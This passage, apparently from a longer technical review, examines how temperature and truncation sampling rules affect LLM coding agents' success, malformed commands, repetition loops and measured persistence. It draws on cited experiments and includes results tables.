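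## The case that the truncation rule matters more than the temperature

Most of the flat results come from temperatures between 0 and 1. Above 1, an agent can keep solving software issues with some variety in its choices, or produce garbled text and lose the ability to write a valid command, depending on which unlikely tokens the truncation rule allows. On this view, a description of a run at T = 2 is incomplete without the truncation rule.

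### Seven sampling rules on the same issues

Roush and colleagues ran agents built on Qwen3.5, a family of open models, on issues from SWE-bench Verified. All the agents used the mini-swe-agent scaffold. Besides unrestricted sampling, top-k, top-p and min-p, they tested three newer rules. Top-H adds tokens from most to least likely until the set's entropy reaches 40% of the whole distribution's entropy. P-less keeps every token whose probability is at least the probability that two random draws from the distribution match. Top-nσ keeps the tokens whose scores are close to the highest score.

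The table shows the share of issues that the 9-billion-parameter model solved. The first three columns cover 100 issues with a limit of 250 steps. The last two cover 50 issues with a limit of 500 steps and a context of 262,000 tokens.

| Rule | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 | 500 steps, T = 1 | 500 steps, T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 34% | 0% | 0% | 46% | 0% |
| Top-k 50 | 37% | 3% | 0% | not run | not run |
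| Top-p 0.9 | 36% | 1% | 0% | 46% | 0% |
| Top-H 0.4 | 33% | 25% | 0% | 56% | 18% |
| Min-p 0.1 | 35% | 50% | 16% | 46% | 48% |
| P-less | 33% | 49% | 50% | 48% | 58% |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 36% | 45% | 51% | 52% | 52% |

At T = 1 the truncation rules are indistinguishable. At T = 2 four of them solve no issues, while top-nσ and P-less solve about half. In the 500-step runs at T = 1.5, top-nσ solved every issue that top-p solved and 26 more. If the two rules were equally good, a split as one-sided as 26 to 0 would occur about once in 34 million times.

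The result also held on 100 new issues. At T = 2, top-nσ solved 46% of them with the 9-billion-parameter model, 62% with a 27-billion one and 53% with a 35-billion one, while top-p solved none with any of them. For the 27-billion model, switching from top-p to top-nσ at T = 2 raised success by 62 percentage points, whereas raising the temperature from 1 to 2 under top-nσ increased it by only 6 points, from 56%.

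### How a higher temperature breaks a command

Suppose an agent is partway through a command and only one token is right. At a temperature of 1, the model gives that token a probability of 0.9, and 100,000 wrong tokens share the remaining 0.1 equally, so each has a probability of 0.000001. Raising the temperature to 2 takes the square root of every probability, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Before rescaling, the right token's 0.9 becomes 0.949 and each wrong token's 0.000001 becomes 0.001, so the wrong tokens add up to 100. After rescaling, the right token has a probability of less than 1%.

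Top-p 0.9 keeps only the right token at T = 1, but at T = 2 it keeps about 90,000 tokens to reach 90% of the probability, and the agent still picks the right one only about 1% of the time. Min-p 0.1 keeps only the right token at both temperatures, because even at T = 2 each wrong token is only about a thousandth as likely as the right one.

Top-k 50 fails for a different reason. It keeps 50 candidates at every temperature, and 49 of them are always wrong. In this example, those 49 tokens have a combined probability of 0.005% at T = 1 and 5% at T = 2. At T = 2, a command of 20 such tokens would be correct 37% of the time, and an agent has to write many commands.

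The numbers in this example are invented, but Roush and colleagues measured similar growth. When ten models wrote fiction, the median number of tokens that top-p 0.9 kept at each step rose from 2 at T = 1 to about 90,000 at T = 2. Over the same range, the median rose from 1 to 14 for min-p, 1 to 21 for P-less and 1 to 54 for Top-H, and stayed at 1 for top-nσ. Agents may have smaller candidate sets, since commands are often more predictable than stories.

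In the coding runs at T = 1.5, agents using top-k wrote an average of 15 malformed commands per run and those using top-p wrote 6.6, compared with 0.08 for top-nσ. To isolate the effect of extra tokens, the researchers changed top-nσ so that it always kept at least two tokens, even when one token had nearly all the probability. Malformed commands rose from 0.04 to 1.4 per run at T = 1.5 and from 0.06 to 9.6 at T = 2, and success fell to 42% and 22%, respectively.

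These counts also show that a single malformed command usually doesn't end a run. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) describes a version of the scaffold that returns an error message after a malformed command and lets the agent continue. The version in the experiment ended runs after repeated format errors. A scaffold that allowed more format errors might keep agents running longer, but an agent that writes garbled text at every turn would still solve no tasks.

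Format errors at high temperature also occur outside agent tasks. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that models asked to draw random numbers at temperatures from 2.5 to 10 often failed to put the numbers in the required box.

### Why top-nσ keeps the same tokens at every temperature

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Top-nσ*, proposed the rule after observing that a model's scores form two groups. Most of the vocabulary has low scores that follow a bell curve, and a few relevant tokens have scores far above it. Top-nσ keeps token i if

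zᵢ ≥ z_max − nσ

where z_max is the highest score, σ is the standard deviation of all the scores and n is a setting, usually 1. Temperature divides every score by T, which also divides the highest score and the standard deviation by T. The condition becomes

zᵢ / T ≥ z_max / T − nσ / T

and multiplying both sides by T gives the original condition again. The candidate set is therefore the same at every temperature above 0.

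Suppose the three highest scores are 20, 19 and 14, and σ is 2. With n = 1 the cutoff is 18, so the rule keeps the first two tokens. At T = 2 the scores are 10, 9.5 and 7, σ is 1 and the cutoff is 9, so the rule keeps the same two. Temperature still changes their probabilities, from 73% and 27% at T = 1 to 62% and 38% at T = 2. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) describes another rule that keeps the same tokens at any temperature, because it selects them from the original scores before applying temperature.

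This stability limits how random a run can become. In the fiction experiment, top-nσ kept only one token at 52% of steps. At those steps, the model picks the same token as greedy decoding at any temperature. An agent using top-nσ at T = 2 may therefore be much less random than a reader would expect from the temperature alone.

### Choosing the candidates before applying temperature

If high temperature harms the output by letting in bad tokens, choosing the candidate tokens before raising the temperature should prevent that harm. Roush and colleagues tested this by selecting the candidates from the probabilities at T = 1 and then sampling among them at a higher temperature. Four models each wrote texts of 8,000 tokens, and another language model rated the quality from 1 to 10.

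| Rule | T = 1 | T = 2, temperature first | T = 2, candidates first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.9 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Top-k 50 | 4.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Top-H 0.4 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| Min-p 0.1 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| P-less | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.2 |

For Top-H, min-p and P-less, choosing the candidate tokens before applying the temperature removed the loss completely. Most of the harm under these rules therefore came from newly admitted tokens rather than from flatter odds among good ones. Top-p recovered only partly because its set already contains bad tokens at T = 1. The median size of that set is 2, but the mean is 73 because top-p admits many tokens whenever the probability is widely spread. Raising the temperature then makes the worst of these tokens more likely. Top-k did not recover at all because it selects the same tokens in either order.

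Top-p did better on a test with fixed scoring rules. On tasks such as turning a web page into a table, selecting the candidates before applying the temperature raised the score of top-p 0.95 at T = 1.5 from 1% to 25%. The experiment did not include agents, so the result applies to them only if commands fail in the same way as long texts.

The order also matters for users of llama.cpp, which truncates first by default. Debian's *llama-server* manual page lists the default rules as top-k 40, top-p 0.95 and min-p 0.05, with top-nσ available but switched off. On the same structured tasks at T = 2, these three rules together scored 22% with truncation first and 8% when Roush and colleagues applied temperature first.

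### When truncation helps short answers

*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) reached a compatible conclusion without testing agents. It tested thirteen open models on school mathematics problems and on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3 under unrestricted sampling, six of the models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, while the other seven lost at most 10.

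At the higher temperature, the share of responses that ran to the length limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points in the six fragile models. These models did not give more wrong answers. La Rosa compared truncation rules on four of the fragile models. At T = 1.3, every rule improved their average accuracy, and the best rule for each model and task brought accuracy back to within six percentage points of its level at T = 0.7.

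Truncation had no lost accuracy to restore in models that had stayed accurate. Among the six stable models with a full comparison, the largest gain from any truncation rule at T = 0.7 or 1 was 3.3 points. With only 50 questions per task, La Rosa could not rule out a gain of up to 9 points.

A model's sensitivity to temperature depends partly on its training. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model and differ only in their later training, yet Hermes lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro and Llama lost 38. A temperature that works well for one agent may therefore cause another with the same architecture to fail.

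The study also shows that responses can reach the limit for different reasons at different temperatures. La Rosa had another language model label a sample of the responses without giving it their temperatures. It labelled all the sampled Llama-3.1 responses that reached the limit at T = 0.7 as coherent but unfinished, and all those that reached it at T = 1.3 as degenerate text. An evaluator who counted both as continued effort would overstate persistence at the higher temperature.

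### At ordinary temperatures

The main objection to this view is that few people run agents at T = 2. La Rosa notes that the usual defaults lie between 0.6 and 1, and in that range the choice of truncation rule made no measurable difference to the coding agents. On this evidence, the rule matters more than the temperature only when the temperature is high enough to harm the agents' performance.

Long reasoning is an exception, because the problem there is too little randomness. Roush and colleagues gave six models competition mathematics problems at T = 0.6. Top-p 0.95 solved 42.4%, min-p 41.7% and top-nσ 41.2%, but Top-H solved only 33.2% and P-less 31.2%. Greedy decoding solved 30.6%. P-less did about as badly as greedy decoding, probably because it usually leaves only one token to choose from, as it did at 93% of steps in the fiction experiment at T = 1. An evaluator can therefore get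 nearly greedy behaviour at a moderate temperature by choosing a strict rule.

The collapse at high temperature also depends on the model. Agents using Google's Gemma-4-31B solved 49% to 55% of 100 issues at T = 1.5 under every rule tested, including top-p. In the fiction experiment, top-p still kept a median of one token with this model at that temperature. Roush and colleagues suspect that a built-in limit on Gemma's scores keeps its distribution peaked, but they did not test this explanation or run the Gemma agents at T = 2.

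All the agents used the same scaffold. They also all ran on open models, because the researchers could not control the samplers of closed ones. Three of the paper's five authors, including Roush and Nguyen, also developed min-p, which gives them an interest in showing that truncation rules matter. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, had found serious faults in the original min-p paper, including that it left out a third of the human ratings. When they tested every rule with the same number of settings on school mathematics problems, min-p did no better than the others.

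This history is a reason to be careful with claims about min-p, but it doesn't explain the coding results. The most stable rule was top-nσ, which came from another group, and min-p solved only 16% of issues at T = 2 in the main comparison. The benchmark used automated tests to check whether issues were solved. Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism does suggest that a user could do better by lowering the temperature than by changing the rule. In the second human study of min-p, the rule had an advantage mainly at settings that received lower ratings than others.

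### Short runs without a decision to stop

At T = 2, the agents that used top-p, top-k, Top-H or unrestricted sampling lasted only 3 to 9 steps before the scaffold ended their runs. They wrote 3 to 5 malformed commands and never submitted a fix. The log contains no decision to give up, but an evaluator who measured persistence by step count would conclude that a high temperature makes agents give up almost at once. Model E, which sampled from its full distribution in the joint testing exercise, also scored lower at high temperature.

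A broken run can look like a voluntary stop. *SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studied models learning to solve mathematics problems by running code over several turns. The code's output was unlike the text the models were trained on. Once it was in their context, they became more likely to generate improbable tokens, which were then added to the context for the next turn. In one run, this led to nonsense by the fourth turn. Some turns contained neither complete code nor an answer because the model had sampled the end-of-response token too early. A scaffold that ends the run when a response contains no command would count such a turn as quitting.

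Truncation can also distort persistence in the opposite direction by removing the option to quit, as top-p did in the first worked example. In the simplified model of quitting, an agent continues with probability 0.9 and quits with probability 0.1 after each setback at T = 1. With n = 1 and σ = 1.9, which Tang and colleagues give as a typical value, top-nσ removes any token less than 15% as likely as the top one at T = 1. Quitting is 11% as likely as continuing, so top-nσ removes it.

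| Rule, temperature applied first | Still working after 20 setbacks, T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 12% | 0.3% |
| Top-p 0.9 | 100% | 0.3% |
| Min-p 0.1 | 12% | 0.3% |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 100% | 100% |

Every row uses the same model, and its text would be coherent throughout, but its measured persistence at T = 1 is either 12% or 100%, depending on the truncation rule. The coding runs at this temperature could not reveal such a difference because they measured only task success.

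Under the truncation rules that kept commands valid, the way coding runs ended also changed with temperature. Agents submitted a fix in 71% to 86% of runs at T = 1 and in 92% to 100% at T = 1.5 and 2. Some of the remaining runs at T = 1 had used up their steps. Counting steps would therefore make agents look more persistent at T = 1, but an agent that submits a fix has chosen to finish, which doesn't show that it gave up.

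## Do repeated failures come from the decoding rule or from the model?

An agent may repeat a failed action at temperature 0 because greedy decoding passes over a better action to which the model gives a reasonable probability. The run then gives a misleading picture of the agent's ability, and a little randomness would correct the error. Alternatively, the model may have learned to give the better action very little probability. In that case the loop reveals a real weakness, and a higher temperature only makes it harder for an evaluator to see.

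Both causes look the same at temperature 0, but not at higher temperatures. If greedy decoding was the problem, raising the temperature should make the agent do about as well as one that had learned the task properly. If the learned probabilities were the problem, the agent will escape the loop but take many more steps than it should.

### Loops under the same decoding rule

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues gave nine open reasoning models 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. They collected 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, using each model's default truncation rules. They counted an answer as a loop if the same 30-gram, a string of 30 consecutive words or tokens, appeared at least 20 times. A looser rule, which counted any 10-gram that appeared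 ten times, raised the loop rate of the model QwQ-32B at T = 0 from 4% to 49%, but nearly all the extra cases they inspected were harmless, such as a formula written out several times.

| Models | Answers that looped at T = 0 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen, 1.5B / 7B / 32B | 76% / 49% / 37% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5B / 7B | 30% / 10% |
| QwQ-32B, teacher of the OpenThinker3 models | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Llama, 8B | 54% |
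| Phi-4-reasoning / Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 43% / 45% |

Every model looped at low temperature, and looping became rarer as the temperature rose. Retries also became rarer at higher temperatures in agents built on diffusion models. This pattern suggests that greedy decoding contributes to repetition, but the decoding rule cannot explain the differences between models. Developers trained the OpenThinker3 models to imitate QwQ-32B's answers, a method called distillation. Under the same greedy decoding, the smaller student model looped in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, its teacher. A student that had copied the teacher's probabilities exactly would have looped no more often than the teacher.

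Looping was also more common on harder problems. The researchers picked the five easiest and five hardest problems in each exam, judged by accuracy at T = 0.8. At T = 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones.

The Phi-4 models were an exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then endlessly repeated a line about how they would present it, and they reached that point more often when the problem was easy. An evaluator who measured effort by length would mistake this repetition for work on a problem the model had already solved.

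### When the right move is hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues offer a proposition to explain how a gap in learning turns into a loop. Suppose there are n equally common kinds of situation, each with its own right action. The training data show the right action with probability 1 − p and an easy one, such as restating a known fact or starting again, with probability p. Suppose also that the model cannot tell the n situations apart. If it gives probability q₀ to the easy action and qᵢ to the action that is right in situation i, its average training loss is

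L = −p log q₀ − ((1 − p) / n) Σᵢ log qᵢ

Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the loss is lowest when q₀ = p and each qᵢ = (1 − p)/n. The model has learned the easy action perfectly but has spread the probability of the right action evenly over n candidates. Greedy decoding picks the easy action whenever p > (1 − p)/n.

Suppose a model gives probability 0.3 to resetting to the starting point and 0.14 to each of five other moves, which it cannot tell apart and only one of which is right. Greedy decoding picks the reset because it is the most likely action, and the reset leads back to the same choice, so the model resets forever. The table shows how temperature changes this, treating each action as one token.

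| Temperature | Reset | Right move | One of the four wrong moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.62 |

Any temperature above 0 ends the endless loop, but none can raise the chance of the right move above one in six, because a higher temperature only makes the six options more equally likely. Greedy decoding is therefore the worst setting for this model. It would be the best setting for a model that had learned the task and gave the right move a probability of 0.7, because it would choose that move every time.

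The researchers tested the idea by training a small model with 85 million parameters to find its way through networks with a start, a junction and five branches. The training walks moved toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. The junction is the hard part because the model has to work out which branch ends at the goal. Under greedy decoding, the model reached the goal in only 5.5% of attempts, although picking a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%.

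Higher temperatures raised success only to about the level of guessing, because the training walks included no examples of trying a different branch. When the researchers added walks that sometimes took a wrong branch, the model succeeded in 72% of attempts at T = 1, but it still averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. With shorter branches, which made the junction easier to learn, the model almost never looped, even under greedy decoding.

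### Small errors that recur

A model can also loop when it has learned almost the right probabilities. In another version of the task, the training walks chose a branch at random, followed it to the end and returned to the start if it was the wrong one. A perfect learner would give each of the five branches a probability of 0.2. The trained model made small errors, such as 0.25 for one branch and 0.15 for another. It made similar errors each time it returned to the junction, so its top choice stayed the same on 80% of consecutive visits.

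The model's second choice stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding never takes the second choice, so this preference came from the model's weights and not from copying its own earlier move.

At T = 0, these small errors had a large effect. The model visited its most-used branch about 12 times per walk and reached the goal in 44% of attempts. At every higher temperature tested, the visits fell to about two per walk and the success rate rose to about 99%. At T = 1, the average walk took 29.6 steps, compared with 29.9 for the walks the model had learned from.

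In this case the low-temperature run understates the model's ability, because sampling at a higher temperature recovers nearly all of the lost performance. At the hard junction it recovers only part, which is why Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap. Raising the temperature reduces looping without correcting the learning error, so how much it helps depends on the size of that error. The researchers removed the cause of the loops by making the training walks slightly less likely to revisit a branch. The model then succeeded in every attempt under greedy decoding and never took the same branch twice.

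There is no list of correct next steps for a real model, so the researchers compared the student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, with its teacher, QwQ-32B. They cut off one of the student's answers where it had started to loop and sampled 50 continuations from each model. GPT-5 then judged whether each continuation contained a useful new insight. At T = 0.7, 1 of the student's continuations did, compared with 34 of the teacher's. At T = 1, the figures were 8 and 32. The student did considerably better at the higher temperature but still had only a quarter as many successes as the teacher, as the proposition about hard actions would predict. The comparison covers a single problem, and the gap was smaller at a loop in another answer.

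### How repetition reinforces itself

In that other answer, the teacher, QwQ-32B, also repeated itself when it continued from a late enough point. From a point before the student had started repeating itself, all five of the teacher's greedy continuations corrected the mistake and eventually solved the problem. From a later point, after the student had repeated itself several times, all five continued the student's loop, because the text already in the context led even a better model to repeat it.

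Once a loop begins, the model becomes more likely to continue it. In two of OpenThinker3-1.5B's looping answers, the probability of the most likely next token climbed toward 1 as the repetitions continued. The researchers deliberately produced the same effect in the hard version of their network task. When one in a thousand training walks only looped, the model's average number of resets per walk at T = 0.2 rose from 6 to 34.

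A loop often starts before any text repeats. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) grouped the sentences of looping answers by the model's internal state as it wrote each one. The model was already cycling through the same few groups in different words before it repeated a sentence exactly. Counting identical text will therefore place the start of a loop too late.

Temperature has less effect the longer a loop has run. Suppose a model gives each token of a repeated 30-token phrase a probability of 0.999. At T = 1 it leaves the phrase in about 3% of repetitions, and at T = 0.5 in about 0.003%. Loops of this kind may also explain the endless answers that some models gave to questions about long documents. Restarting a stuck agent at a higher temperature with its context intact could help little, even if that temperature would have prevented the loop.

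### What a recorded failure does to the next call

An agent's context contains its failed calls as well as its own reasoning, and Gumaan measured what they contribute. Let C be the context before a call, a the failed call and o the error message. The corrective gain is

G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C, a, o)

A positive gain means the record of the failure makes the same call less likely, as developers intend. On the simulated office tools, the gain was negative for all six small models. It averaged −17.4, or about −1.03 per token, which multiplies the odds of each token in the failed call by 2.8.

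A record of failure puts the text of the call into the context and also reports that the call did not work. To separate these effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, n, that the system had received the call:

copying = log P(a | C, a, n) − log P(a | C)

meaning = log P(a | C, a, o) − log P(a | C, a, n)

The copying and meaning terms add up to −G. For the smallest model, copying contributed 21.7 and meaning 2.2, and on average over the six models copying accounted for 83% of the effect. The presence of the call's text made a repeat far more likely, and the error message raised the probability slightly further, possibly because it named the tool and the argument again. When three of the models had to repair Python programs, the interpreter's error messages did make them less likely to repeat the faulty code, but copying had a many times larger effect in the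 opposite direction.

The failed call's share rose from 0.06 to 0.54 on average, but the models differed widely. It rose from 0.14 to 0.88 for the 135-million-parameter model and from 0.01 to 0.25 for a Llama model with 1.2 billion parameters. The effect is in the model's probabilities, so sampling at T = 1 would not remove it.

Besides keeping and deleting failures, Gumaan's greedy runs with the 0.5-billion-parameter model covered four other ways of handling them.

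| What happens after a failed call | Failed actions that copied an earlier failed one | Runs that ended in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call and error stay in the context | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| The same, plus an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| A short description replaces the call | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Call stays, but the software bans its exact text | 8% | 12% | 42% |
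| Description and ban together | 7% | 4% | 33% |
| Scaffold deletes the failure | 80% | 67% | 33% |

Deleting the failure led to the most repetition, so Gumaan concludes that the context after a failure has to differ from the context before it in some way besides including the failed call. The short descriptions met that condition by giving the attempt number, the tool and the type of error without quoting the call.

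The instruction raised the number of tasks solved from 10 to 14, but its effect on repetition was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The description and the ban reduced repetition but did not increase the number of tasks solved, partly because 18% of the model's actions were still prose instead of calls.

These runs seem to contradict the finding that a recorded failure makes a repeat more likely, since the agent repeated itself less when the record stayed. The results probably differ because the failed calls came from different sources. To measure the increase, Gumaan inserted errors into correct calls, producing faulty calls that the models were unlikely to write before seeing them. In the free runs, the failed calls were the model's own first choices. It would have made them again without the record, and seeing the failure made that somewhat less likely.

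A larger model behaved like the agent in the free runs. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) took 300 points from the runs of an agent built on Qwen3-8B and sampled the agent's next action eight times from each. The agent repeated its latest call in 3.3% of samples when that call and its result were in the context, and in 48.8% when they were not. The repeated calls had not necessarily failed, but the result shows that sampling alone does not prevent repetition when the agent has no record of what it did.

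### Retrying after a failed attempt

Whether a scaffold should clear the context matters most when an agent starts a whole task again. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models an agent whose first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and whose later attempts, made with the failed ones still in the context, succeed with a lower probability p₁. The chance of success within K attempts is

1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)

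Yang applied this formula to results published by Verdent, a company that makes a coding agent. The agent solved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified issues in one attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts at the same issue. If the attempts were independent, it would have solved 98.6% within three, 17.4 percentage points more than it did. The formula matches the real figure if p₁, the chance of success in a contaminated context, is 0.113. If each attempt has eight steps and every step must succeed, the error rate per step rises about sevenfold, from 3.4% in a clean context to 23.9% in a contaminated one.

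This is weak evidence for contamination. The formula has one free value, p₁, and Yang fitted it to the only result it had to match, so a close fit was guaranteed. Differences in difficulty between issues could produce the same scores. Without any contamination, an agent that always solved 76% of the issues, needed a second or third attempt for another 5% and could never solve the rest would score almost exactly the same as Verdent's.

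Yang's other data make this explanation more likely. Two coding agents that began each retry with a fresh context fell even further below the independent model's predictions. One solved 33.2% of issues in one attempt and 49.5% in five, compared with a predicted 86.7% in five. Yang attributes those gaps to difficulty, which could also account for much of Verdent's gap.

Yang recommends clearing the context before every retry and says this always helps. That is true in Yang's mathematical model, which assumes that a cleared context restores p₀ and that each attempt is an independent draw. Greedy decoding breaks the second assumption, as the 80% repeat rate in Gumaan's runs shows. Clearing the context and raising the temperature therefore depend on each other. Clearing removes text that the agent might copy, and sampling supplies the variation lost by clearing the context.

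### Adding noise to the observations

Randomness can also enter through what the agent sees. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) had OpenAI's o1 direct a robot arm to open a lockbox within 20 steps. The lockbox had four moving parts that blocked one another in a hidden pattern. The agent solved 8 of 10 trials whether it received camera images or an exact description of each part's position, and it took fewer steps with the images (11 against 15). OpenAI fixes o1's temperature at 1, so greedy decoding cannot explain why the exact description failed to help.

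The researchers suspected that mistakes in reading the images were useful. They tested this in a simulation with GPT-4o by falsifying a set share of the reports on whether a part had moved. With accurate reports, the agent solved 23% of trials. When 40% of the reports were false, it solved 2.85 times as many, about two thirds. Success fell when the share of false reports rose further.

Loops showed the opposite trend. The researchers counted a loop whenever a series of three or more actions appeared at least twice in a trial. About 80% of trials contained one when the reports were accurate, and the share was about a quarter lower at the best noise level. When a part fails to move, an accurate report shows the agent the same state as before and gives it no new reason to try something else, while a false report changes the context.

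The link between loops and success is a correlation across noise levels, with 30 trials at each, and false reports may have helped in some way other than by breaking loops. The experiment does show that success can rise because an error interrupts a loop, without any improvement in the agent's reasoning. A higher success rate at a higher temperature could have the same explanation.

### Temperature compared with other remedies

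Rewriting the failure record changes the context, while a ban changes which calls the agent can write. A repetition penalty lowers the score of every token that has already appeared. This does little to favor a corrected call over the failed one, because the two usually share most of their tokens and would incur nearly the same penalty. Gumaan's ban avoids this problem by blocking only the last token of a failed call, and only when all the tokens before it match.

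Even with a precise ban on repetition, an agent can keep making the same mistake. In one of Gumaan's runs, the agent tried to write a file by making the same faulty call five times. With the ban in place, it kept making the faulty call but added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. No two calls were identical, so the run had a repetition score of zero, but the agent was no closer to writing the file.

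Chen and colleagues compared several remedies on CodeGym, a benchmark of tasks that require many tool calls. They counted a loop when an agent repeated a call and got the same result. The agent, built on Qwen3-8B, had to summarise its history whenever it exceeded about 4,000 tokens.

| Remedy | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| Agent writes a reflection when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% |
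| Software blocks duplicate calls | 46.7% | 25.3% |
| Agent keeps its full history | 29.0% | 31.7% |
| Training with a penalty for repeated calls | 15.0% | 24.7% |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% |

DeLoop trains the model on its own loops. Each example pairs a repeated call with the first non-repeating action the agent took later in the same run, and training makes that later action more likely. DeLoop therefore changes the model's learned probabilities, while the blocker stops repeated calls without changing those probabilities. With the blocker running, the agent still tried to repeat an earlier call in 71% of tasks, about as often as without it. After DeLoop training, it tried to in 14% of tasks.

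After this training, the average number of steps per task fell from 15.0 to 4.7, while the agent solved about as many tasks as before. A step-based measure of persistence would have fallen by about two thirds.

Removing loops raised task success more in larger models. DeLoop increased the share of tasks solved from 37.7% to 44.8% with Qwen3-32B and by a similar amount with Qwen3-14B, but by less than one point with the 8-billion-parameter model. The larger models probably made better use of the steps saved.

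None of these agent experiments directly compares temperature with the other remedies. Changing the temperature is the easiest, since it needs no retraining and no change to the scaffold. But unlike a ban, it affects every token the model was already getting right.

### Does the problem disappear in stronger models?

The evidence suggests that in small models, repeated failures come from both the model and the decoding rule. Errors in the learned probabilities make a repeated action the most likely one, and greedy decoding then picks it again and again. Sampling recovers most of the lost performance when the errors are slight, but much less when the right action is hard to learn.

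The evidence on whether larger models loop less is mixed. Larger models did loop less within the families that Pipis and colleagues tested. But Duan and colleagues found no clear link between size and looping on LoopBench, a set of 700 puzzles and long calculations that they designed to provoke loops. The Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters looped in 29%, 27% and 31% of LoopBench answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 looped in only 5% to 7%, and in none of their answers to AIME problems. When the researchers varied the temperature, higher values reduced loops, but repeated strings of digits still occurred at T = 1.

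The copying effect that Gumaan found was also weaker in larger models within each family. Extending the trend suggests that the effect would vanish at about 38 billion parameters, but the estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion depending on which one of the six models is left out. Gumaan reports the estimate mainly to warn against relying on it, since the largest model tested had only 1.7 billion parameters.

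Larger models do make related mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running total over many turns and planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reasoned before answering were not affected. If the same holds for failed tool calls, reasoning could protect current agents from much of what Gumaan measured, but adding numbers is a very different task from recovering from a blocked plan.

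Capable agents still repeat calls. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash repeated at least one call exactly in 30% to 45% of question-answering tasks when it planned one step at a time, and in 2% to 6% when it planned all its steps in advance. In *DeLoop*, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the runs in which it looped and 12% of the others. Loops may be more common on harder tasks, so that gap does not show how many failures the loops caused.

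A model that makes single decisions well can still loop on longer tasks. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev-1.13.0, which chose the right tool in all 200 one-step cases. On three benchmarks with longer tasks, repeated actions made up 48%, 88% and 77% of the steps in its failed runs. Some of its successful runs also contained repeated actions.

These results show that stronger agents repeat themselves, but not how much of the repetition comes from decoding and how much from the model's learned probabilities. Separating the two would require comparing how the same agent responds to the same failures at several temperatures. The experiments that have separated them used small models or text without tools. For the strongest current agents, it is untested whether a loop at temperature 0 is an effect of the decoding rule or reflects a weakness in the model.

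## Does more varied behaviour bring more recovery?

A higher temperature should help an agent recover from a setback if it makes the agent's behaviour more varied and if more varied behaviour makes recovery more likely. Experiments mostly support the first condition, as long as the truncation rule doesn't exclude the extra tokens. The link between variety and recovery is much weaker. More varied behaviour may include new approaches, but it may also consist of new mistakes or the same approach in different words.

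### More distinct commands, lower scores

In the joint testing exercise, Seah and colleagues ran Models E and F at temperatures of 0.55, 0.7, 0.85, 1.0 and 1.15, with ten attempts per task. On the Intercode puzzles, Model E wrote about 142% more distinct tool messages at the highest temperature than at the lowest, but its average score was about 39% lower. It did best at around 0.85 to 1.0, so the drop came at the top of the tested range.

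Model F, which often gave up, did best at a temperature of 0.55 but changed much less overall. Its number of distinct messages showed no clear relation to temperature. The testers think its truncation rules (top-p 0.95 and top-k 64) limited the effect, since Model E had none. They did not test this explanation by swapping the rules between the models.

The exercise's list of key findings shows the decline in Model F and describes Model E as largely unaffected. The list probably has the two labels swapped, because two separate parts of the detailed analysis describe Model E's decline.

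Model E's results don't prove that variety lowers scores, because failed runs are longer and so can contain more distinct messages. Across both models, failed runs with the standard prompt averaged 133 messages and successful ones 28. If Model E solved 70% of the puzzles at the lowest temperature and 43% at the highest (a 39% fall), and its failed and successful runs kept those average lengths, the average run would grow from about 60 messages to 88, a 48% rise, only because more runs failed. This could explain up to a third of the increase in distinct messages.

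Puzzle difficulty may also explain the link between repetition and low scores. Seah and colleagues found that puzzles on which Model E repeated many messages had very low scores at every temperature. When another language model labelled the transcripts, it marked both fixation on one approach and switching back and forth between approaches more often on hard puzzles.

The testers warn that their confidence intervals are wide, especially when they split the results by temperature. They also scored only final results and did not measure how often either model recovered after a failed command at each temperature.

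### Best settings in the middle

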